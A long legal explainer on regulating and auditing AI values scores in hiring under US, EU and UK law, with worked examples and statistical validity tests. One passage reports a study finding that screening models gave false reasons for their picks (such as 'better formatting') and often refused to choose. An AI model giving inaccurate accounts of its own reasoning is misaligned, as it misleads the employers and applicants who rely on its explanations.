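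A plaintiff can get much the same material through discovery, but later and at her own expense. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let her "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, so she can ask to read the scorer's logs and run essays through it. The company must produce whatever it controls, which normally includes records that its contract entitles it to get from the vendor. She can subpoena the vendor for the rest. Her requests must be proportionate to the case. A judge would probably order the company to produce the prompt and the points for everyone who applied for the same job, but would be less likely to order disclosure of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because an expert can run a paired test without them.

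The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony without first receiving a complaint. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. State attorneys general have similar powers. So does New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, whose commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These agencies generally keep what they collect confidential, so an applicant may learn little from an investigation that ends without a case.

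An employer that buys scores can demand an audit only if its contract gives it that right. Reed Smith advises employers to negotiate audit rights and promises about bias testing before they buy. For a values score, the contract should also entitle the employer to the full prompt, the points for each value, the model version used for each score, and notice before the vendor changes any of them.

| Who | How | Prompts, scores and logs | Model version | Main obstacle |
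|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC investigator | Subpoena after a charge | Yes, if relevant to the charge | Yes | The agency may not investigate |
| Plaintiff | Discovery after suing | Yes, usually with limits on who sees them | Yes, and she may be able to test it | Cost |
| FTC or state attorney general | Investigative demand | Yes | Yes | The applicant may never see the results |
| Employer | Contract with the vendor | Only what the contract provides | Only what the contract provides | The vendor may refuse to agree |
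| Applicant who has not sued | Her file, if the score is a consumer report, and notices under state law | Perhaps the score, rarely the prompt | In Colorado from 2027 | Trade-secret exceptions |

If a public agency uses the system, anyone can also request the agency's prompts under freedom-of-information law. The federal statute exempts a vendor's confidential commercial information, but an agency that wrote its own rubric could not easily rely on that exemption.

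### Trade secrets and missing logs

Trade secrecy is not a complete defence to a demand for records. A judge will normally let the plaintiff's lawyers and experts see the material and forbid them to share it. EEOC staff commit a crime if they publicise what they learn from an investigation before the agency sues.

A public employer may be barred from dismissing people based on scores they cannot check. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a vendor's secret formula and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that they had no fair way to check their scores. He reasoned that the vendor could keep its formula secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. This argument depends on a legal right to keep one's job,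 so it would not normally help an applicant.

Missing logs cause more trouble. EEOC rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, and to keep everything relevant to a charge until the case ends. A score is plainly a hiring record. A prompt containing instructions for grading applicants should probably be treated like a paper scoring guide, though a company that overwrote its prompt might argue that it was only software.

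If a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. If the software never recorded reasons, no evidence has been lost and the court has nothing to punish, though the company would still have to explain the rejection.

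A rerun may be impossible even with complete logs, because AI developers retire old models. If the vendor rented its model from one of them, the version that graded the applicant may be unavailable to anyone by the time a judge orders a test. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask early for the vendor to preserve access to that version, or at least to run the test essays before it is retired.

### New York City's bias audits

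New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but the law does not require a comparison by religion. An audit could therefore find no bias in a tool that gave every Sabbath observer a failing score.

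New York City's rules for Local Law 144 include a hypothetical tool that scores "culture fit". The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, both far below the four-fifths benchmark. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio, but it could still lose a discrimination suit. Comparing groups at the median may also miss disparities, since two groups can be equally likely to score above it but very unequally likely to reach a cut-off of 60.

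The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It covers the logistics company's automatic cut-off. A company that counted the values score for 40% and an interview for 60% would probably not need an audit.

An employer using a tool for the first time may also rely on an audit of other employers' data. That makes sense for a standard typing test. But with a values score, the logistics company could rely on an audit of data from a bank with a completely different values statement when it starts grading its drivers.

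The duty to notify applicants may be more useful to the Sabbath observer than the audit. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city which characteristics the tool will assess. If the notice said that the company grades availability, she could ask for an accommodation before the model assessed her essay. Applicants can also ask for another selection process, but nothing in the city's rules obliges the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates their position when it describes a right to opt out of the tool.

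Enforcement has been poor. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that students checked the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found 14 audits and 12 notices. This doesn't prove the others broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives a score.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement and called it ineffective. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems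 in the same audits. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about.

That may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale reports that he has more staff, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation.

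### California, Illinois and New Jersey

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover religion along with every other trait in the state's discrimination statute. They do not require an audit, but they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone sues, including how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years, much longer than the federal minimum.

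Under a California provision, online application technology that ranks or screens people by their schedules may discriminate by religious creed. If it does, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and must give applicants a way to request an accommodation. The logistics company's scorer offers no way to do so, so it would probably fail in California even if federal disparate-impact law changes.

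From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for hiring decisions, and to give them access to information about it. Wiley Rein's *AI in Hiring* (2026) notes that applicants will also be able to opt out. There is an exception for an employer that uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that grades drivers on the criterion "shares our higher purpose" would have trouble claiming this exception.

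Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but it does not require an audit. The amendment also forbids AI uses that subject people to discrimination on a protected ground, which includes religion. Reed Smith notes that it bans using zip codes as a proxy.

New Jersey's December 2025 rules clarify that the state's discrimination statute, which protects creed, covers disparate impact from automated tools even when an employer bought the tool from someone else. Reed Smith lists screening by availability among the rules' examples of possible discrimination. Wiley Rein says the rules add no new substantive duties, so employers there don't have to commission an audit or send a special notice.

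### Colorado and the federal challenge

Colorado went furthest and then retreated. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to assess the impact of "high-risk" systems and guard against algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that it would have to redesign its product around Colorado's views on fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to National Law Review (2026). Three days later the court halted enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general.

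On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's suit might delay it, but the new law drops the duties that xAI mainly objected to. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it also drops the impact assessments. Colorado therefore has no compulsory audit either.

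Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to any score that is more than a trivial factor in a hiring decision and affects the outcome, a much wider test than New York City's. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. On request, the employer must also give the tool's name, developer and version number, and the kinds and sources of data the tool used, as far as the vendor has supplied these. The employer may withhold trade secrets if it says so.

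The Sabbath observer could then correct a false fact about herself, such as a namesake's post attributed to her. She could not make the company correct the 3 points for availability, because the legal right to correction doesn't cover scores or opinions. She could also ask for a human review, which the company must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer would have to read her essay and the other original evidence, and could not simply defer to the score.

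Vendors must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. Employers must keep whatever records they need to show compliance, which "may include" the same items. The law does not mention prompts. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Applicants can still sue under the state's older discrimination statute, which covers religion and creed. In those suits, the new law divides fault between employer and vendor, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

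| Place | Does it cover religion? | Is an audit compulsory? | Notices and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | No | Yes, every year | Notice ten business days before use |
| California | Yes | No, but testing counts as evidence | Four years of records; privacy notices from 2027 |
| Illinois | Yes | No | Notice that the employer uses AI |
| New Jersey | Yes, as creed | No | No new duties |
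| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, through its discrimination statute | No | Notice, explanation after a rejection, three years of records |

The Justice Department intervened after a December 2025 executive order told agencies to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal policy. The order described Colorado's first law as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). It cannot cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

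Laws written specifically for AI, like New York City's, are the easiest targets for the executive order. California, Illinois and New Jersey mostly apply their ordinary discrimination statutes to software, and Title VII expressly leaves such statutes in place unless they require or allow something Title VII forbids. An employer that stopped complying because of the order would be taking a serious risk.

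### Turning the slogan into tests

None of these laws requires anyone to show that a values score measures the values. A vendor's promise that its model is "aligned to our values" can't be true or false until the employer has written down what each value means and what evidence earns points for it. ChatGPT's labels in the humanities grants case could not be checked against a definition of DEI because the prompt never gave one. Once the definitions exist, the promise becomes at least three claims that an auditor can test.

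The first claim is that the model grades as trained people would. Suppose the logistics company trains a panel of three managers on its rubric. The panel grades 200 essays without seeing the model's scores, and a majority decides whether each essay passes. The results are as follows.

| | Panel passes | Panel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 70 | 30 |
| Model fails | 30 | 70 |

They agree on 140 essays, or 70%. But each passes half the essays, so two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the model achieves:

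κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 200 essays, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.53. There is no official pass mark, and the most useful comparison is with how well two managers agree when they work separately. If they reach only 0.45, the rubric is vague and the model is doing about as well as anyone could, but if they reach 0.8, the model is much worse than a manager.

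Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly everybody passes. If the model and the panel each passed 180 of the 200 essays, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. A vendor could then advertise 85% agreement even though kappa was only 0.17.

An auditor should also read the essays on which the model and the panel disagree. Here the model fails 30 of the 100 people the panel would have passed. If a dozen of those 30 essays mention a church, possible religious discrimination is a bigger concern than kappa.

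The second claim is that the same essay gets the same score each time. Suppose an applicant's scores average 62 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a single run, she has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 60. Averaging nine independent runs would cut that chance to about 2%. A vendor can force identical scores by changing the model's settings or storing the first result, but this only hides the problem if a trivial change to the essay still changes the score.

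The third claim is that irrelevant wording doesn't matter, which the auditor can check with placebo pairs. For a values score, pasting in a phrase from the company's own website is an especially useful test. If adding "I share your passion for integrity" raises the score by eight points, the model gives people higher scores for flattery.

### Testing whether the better candidate wins

Agreement with managers is a weak standard if the managers are poor judges. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on human opinion in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate was deliberately made more qualified. They took 186 real job descriptions and had models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a worse version, or added preferred ones to make a better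 version. A valid screener should always choose the better version and should decline to choose between reworded résumés with equal qualifications.

The test covered nine models from 2024 and 2025. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 55%. When they differed by three, most models exceeded 95%. For most models, the majority of errors came from refusing to choose rather than choosing the worse candidate. Newer models would probably do better, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

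The models were somewhat less accurate when the résumés differed in soft skills such as passion and curiosity (81%) than when they differed in educational credentials (85%), and most values are closer to soft skills. When the models picked between equal candidates, they sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar, so an auditor shouldn't accept a model's written explanation as proof that it applied the rubric.

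The logistics company could adapt the method by writing pairs of essays that are identical except that one adds a further example of honesty, such as reporting a damaged parcel. The model should score the longer essay higher for honesty and give both essays the same scores for the other values. This test is cheap and needs no panel, but it checks only easy cases. Castleman and colleagues did not test religion, and they say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

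### Accurate but unlawful, inaccurate but lawful

A scorer could pass all these tests and still be illegal to use. If the hardware shop's faith scorer matched a panel of pastors with a kappa of 0.95, gave the same score every time and ignored irrelevant wording, using it would still be religious discrimination. Improving the model would only make the discrimination more consistent. The Sabbath observer's 3 points may also be accurate without being legal to use.

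No general law requires a private employer's hiring test to work. Suppose a Texas company scores drivers for "grit" with a model that agrees with its managers no better than chance. Title VII requires an employer to prove that a test is job-related only if the test has a disparate impact, and near-random scores will tend to affect every group equally. The company is wasting its money and treating applicants arbitrarily, but it is probably not breaking discrimination law. If an outside vendor supplied the score as a consumer report, the vendor's duty of accuracy might still matter.

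Castleman and colleagues write that a model can be "valid yet unfair", so an auditor has to report on accuracy and discrimination separately. A certificate that covers only accuracy is no defence to a discrimination claim.

### When the claim is deceptive

Inaccuracy becomes a legal problem for a vendor that has advertised accuracy. The FTC Act requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and the Act covers deception of business customers as well as households.

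IntelliVision sold facial-recognition software that it said had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. Ferguson, then a commissioner, agreed with the case but declined to define "bias". He reasoned that because IntelliVision had not defined the word either, it had to be able to support its claim under every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word. A vendor that advertises "values alignment" without defining it takes on the same burden.

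Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC announced a case alleging that Workado had built the tool for academic writing and that independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. Similarly, a vendor that had tested its scorer only on managers' essays would have little basis for promising that it works on drivers' essays. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on either theory.

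In a different kind of AI case, the FTC on 22 December 2025 set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It found that the facts it had alleged did not break the law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* recounts Ferguson's earlier objection that the tool had lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. The reversal helps a vendor whose customer uses its general-purpose model as a religious test, but not a vendor that lies about its own product. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* reports that the agency said at the time it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI".

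In the worked example, "aligned to our values" alone may be too vague to be deceptive, like "great service". "Grades like your own trained managers" is a factual claim, and a kappa of 0.4 between the system and the managers would contradict it if the managers reach 0.8 with each other. "Agrees with experts 70% of the time" is literally true, but it could well mislead a customer who doesn't know that chance alone gives 50%. A promise that the score is "free of religious bias" needs support from paired tests on religion, which a New York City audit would not provide.

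### Federal purchasing rules on neutrality

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It defines neutral models as ones that do not favour ideological "dogmas" such as DEI. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how the model works.

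The order governs what federal agencies buy. It does not apply to the logistics company, a bank or a state university, and it gives rejected applicants no right to sue. A vendor might advertise that its model meets the federal standard, but an employer would learn very little from that about how the model grades essays against a particular values statement.

Even for federal agencies, the order restricts only the judgements that a developer intentionally builds into a model, and it exempts those that the user's prompt asks for. An agency could therefore buy a model that complies with the order and then instruct it to mark applicants down for supporting or opposing DEI. The purchasing rules would not stop that, but the First Amendment would still apply because the agency chose the criterion.

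## European and British law

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature by banning some AI scores of people. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, has prohibited "social scoring" since February 2025. The ban covers public bodies and private companies in every sector, whereas Florida's and Tennessee's laws on social credit scores cover financial institutions. It binds users and vendors, including vendors outside the EU that sell their systems there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The United Kingdom has no such statute, so applicants there rely on data-protection and equality law.

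### The ban on social scoring

The ban applies only if a system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

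*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets each element. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Suppose the logistics company opens depots in Germany and England and uses the same scorer there. Under the guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and personal characteristics include reliability, interests and preferences. Losing a job clearly counts as worse treatment. The score need not be the only cause of that treatment if it plays a sufficiently important role, and it can come from an outside vendor. A bonus for holding the favoured beliefs can also count as worse treatment, because it leaves everyone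 else worse off.

The time requirement is harder to meet. The Commission thinks it excludes a one-off grade based on data from one very specific context. Marking an essay fits that description, but scoring several years of someone's social-media posts does not.

The main dispute would be about whether the company used data from a context unrelated to hiring. The applicant who lost points for a post supporting rent control wrote it as part of a political argument and had no reason to expect an employer to grade it. The European Commission's examples of banned systems include a government rating scheme in which social-media activity influences people's job opportunities, and a private insurer's use of unrelated bank data to set life insurance premiums. If a regulator investigated, the company would have to show that it had processed only data related to hiring.

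The company could reply that hiring is a specific, legitimate purpose, and that the European Commission accepts lawful "specific employee evaluations". It also has a good argument from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which give a recruitment tool that searches social media as an example of a high-risk system. High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain duties, so using social media to find or assess candidates cannot always be social scoring. But under the same draft, the ban prevails over the high-risk rules where a system falls under both.

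The ban probably covers the company's system, because the model grades years of posts on any subject and the company rejects people based on the total. The company's reply would be stronger if the search were limited to professional sites or to posts relevant to driving. The ban probably would not cover a system that graded only essays.

The Sabbath observer lost points because of her essay, so she would have trouble showing that the company took the data from an unrelated context. The ban is much more useful to people marked down for their political opinions. The European Commission notes that it can cover unfair treatment of people whom discrimination law does not protect.

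### Beliefs inferred from faces

The AI Act separately bans systems that categorise individuals based on their biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, race, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that claims to deduce someone's religion from a face or a tattoo.

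This ban covers almost no values scores, because the Commission excludes categorisation by clothing, accessories and social-media activity. It therefore does not cover a model that infers Islam from a headscarf, Christianity from a cross or party allegiance from posts. A ban on inferring emotions at work from biometric data may matter more. It would probably stop an interview tool from grading an applicant's "passion for our mission" from their face or voice, but not from a transcript.

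### Hiring systems as high-risk AI

A values score that is not covered by these bans is still a high-risk system if an employer uses it for hiring. The European Commission's draft covers any scoring or ranking that appreciably influences the choice of candidates, even if recruiters can override it. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in logging. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

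Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. That gives vendors a reason to launch early, although a vendor that replaces the underlying language model may well lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Two other changes in the European Union's amending regulation would help an auditor. Vendors and employers may now process data on people's religion to test for bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. An employer with a good paired test might therefore be unable to justify collecting applicants' religions. An employer that does collect this data must keep it from other parties, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. Equality bodies can go through the authorities that supervise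 AI products to obtain documents that the Act requires, but vendors will have few such documents before the main duties begin.

### Data protection and automated rejection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to values scores, and it protects a person who keeps the Sabbath more than the AI Act does. It forbids organisations to process data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or union membership unless an exception applies. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. By that reasoning, they cover both a sentence about keeping the Sabbath and a belief that a model infers.

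The company might rely on explicit consent, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can refuse freely. It could also argue that an applicant had "manifestly made public" her views by posting them. That argument works for a post in which she says she is a Baptist, but it is weak for a belief that a model infers from her taste in music, since she never published that belief. Ferguson's view that a company may draw any conclusion from lawfully obtained data has no equivalent in the GDPR.

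The GDPR also generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions authorised by law. If the decision relies on data about beliefs, it requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The logistics company's automatic cut-off would therefore almost certainly be unlawful in Germany when applied to the Sabbath observer.

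A vendor cannot avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to its customer. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Software that ranks job applicants would likewise be making an automated decision if a recruiter approved whatever it recommended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points to Dutch guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention.

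*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used the data to reach its result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be. If the system's owner claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

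The logistics company could tell the Sabbath observer that she got 3 points out of 20 for availability because she ruled out Saturdays, and that one more point would have saved her application. But it should first check that explanation by running her essay through the system again without the sentence about the Sabbath.

Lenders face a stricter rule. According to the European Commission, the EU's new consumer credit directive forbids them to use belief data or information from social networks to assess a borrower's creditworthiness. A European bank therefore could not grade a borrower's posts for "community values", even if the grade did not amount to social scoring.

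Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may generally reject people automatically if it tells them about the decision and lets them challenge it and ask for human intervention. The stricter rule remains for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. The Sabbath observer has the better argument that this rule applies, because the sentence the company processed reveals religion as well as availability, though the company would say it graded only availability. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account.

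Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited AI recruitment tools from several vendors that had agreed to take part. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools inferred gender and ethnicity from names, and some let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics. The ICO (2024) made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that the audits excluded generative AI, so they provide little evidence about how a language model grades values.

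### Religion or belief at work

Directive 2000/78 requires every EU country to ban discrimination at work over religion or belief. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), the Court of Justice interpreted "religion or belief" to include philosophical and spiritual beliefs. The phrase does not include ordinary political opinions, though some EU countries protect those under their own laws.

An employer can breach EU equality law before anyone applies for a job. The European Commission cites two rulings in which the Court of Justice found discrimination in employers' public statements about whom they would not hire, even though they were not recruiting at the time. If the logistics company published a values statement requiring drivers to live by Christian principles, an equality body might be able to challenge the statement before any applicant was rejected.

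The Sabbath observer would claim indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. If a neutral rule disadvantages people of her religion, the employer must show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Directive does not require employers to accommodate religion, but a court deciding whether the rule is necessary would ask whether other drivers could cover Saturdays.

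The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Prais v Council* (1976), in which a Jewish applicant for an EU job could not sit an exam on a religious holiday. It held that an employer should try to avoid such dates if the candidate mentions them in good time, but that she had mentioned hers too late. The Sabbath observer told the company about her observance in her first document, but she could still lose if no alternative was workable. A Christian care worker lost for that reason in *Mba v Merton* (2013), after an English children's home required her to work on Sundays.

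Religious employers have less freedom in Europe than in the United States. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court of Justice held that a church body may require a particular religion only where the job genuinely calls for it, and that national courts must be able to check whether it does. A German church school could not score every applicant for a cleaning job on faith without showing that the job calls for it.

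### Philosophical belief in Britain

The UK's Equality Act 2010 also protects religion, philosophical belief and the lack of either. British tribunals have accepted many beliefs that would fail the American test, under which a moral belief must occupy the place of a religion. They apply five conditions from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an executive's belief in man-made climate change:

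- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief and not an opinion based on the present state of the evidence.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with others' fundamental rights.

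Tribunals have accepted ethical veganism, support for Scottish independence and opposition to critical race theory as protected beliefs, but not devotion to Rangers football club. A developed political philosophy can qualify, but support for a party alone cannot. An applicant who only favours rent control would probably not be protected, although a committed socialist might be. Northern Ireland has a separate law that protects political opinion directly.

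*Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) made the last condition much easier to meet. A think tank had not renewed Maya Forstater's contract after she said publicly that people cannot change sex. The first tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect. The appeal tribunal disagreed, holding that only extreme views, comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, fail this condition. An employer therefore cannot defend a values score by showing that many people find a belief offensive.

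The courts next considered how far an employee may go in expressing a protected belief. Kristie Higgs, a Christian, worked at an English school as a pastoral administrator and work experience manager, according to Cloisters' *Manifestation of belief*. In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal recounts that she had posted messages on her personal Facebook account opposing the teaching of "gender fluidity" in schools. A parent complained, and the school dismissed her for gross misconduct.

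The Court of Appeal held that an employer discriminates if it dismisses an employee merely because it, or somebody else, objects to a protected belief the employee has expressed. If the employer acts because the employee expressed the belief in an objectionable way, it must prove that its response was proportionate. 11KBW's *Landmark Court of Appeal judgment after school worker was dismissed* describes this as a defence of objective justification, which British law does not normally allow for direct discrimination. Some of Higgs's posts used insulting language, but she had mostly copied other people's words, and nobody suggested that she had mistreated a pupil. The court found the dismissal disproportionate and ruled in her favour.

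The ruling would help the applicant who told the logistics company that he could not celebrate same-sex marriages but would treat every colleague with courtesy. He expressed his belief politely, so the company could not object to his manner, and failing him for his answer would very probably be direct discrimination. A conservative employer would face the same problem if it marked down an applicant for a serious belief that transgender people have the right to define their own gender.

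An automatic cut-off is hard to defend under *Higgs*, even when someone has been abusive online, because nobody considers how bad the words were or whether a lesser response would be enough.

### The same applicants in three places

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sabbath observer loses points for availability | Good accommodation claim, but unsettled if only software read her essay | Indirect discrimination, unless the company can justify the rule | Indirect discrimination, unless the company can justify the rule |
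| Another applicant loses points for a post supporting rent control | Lawful in many states, but not in California | Probably banned social scoring | Probably not belief discrimination, but data-protection law applies |
| Software rejects them without human review | Generally lawful | Generally unlawful | Lawful with safeguards, but generally not if the decision uses belief data |
| They ask for an explanation | No general right | Right to an intelligible explanation | Similar right, but the EU rulings do not bind |
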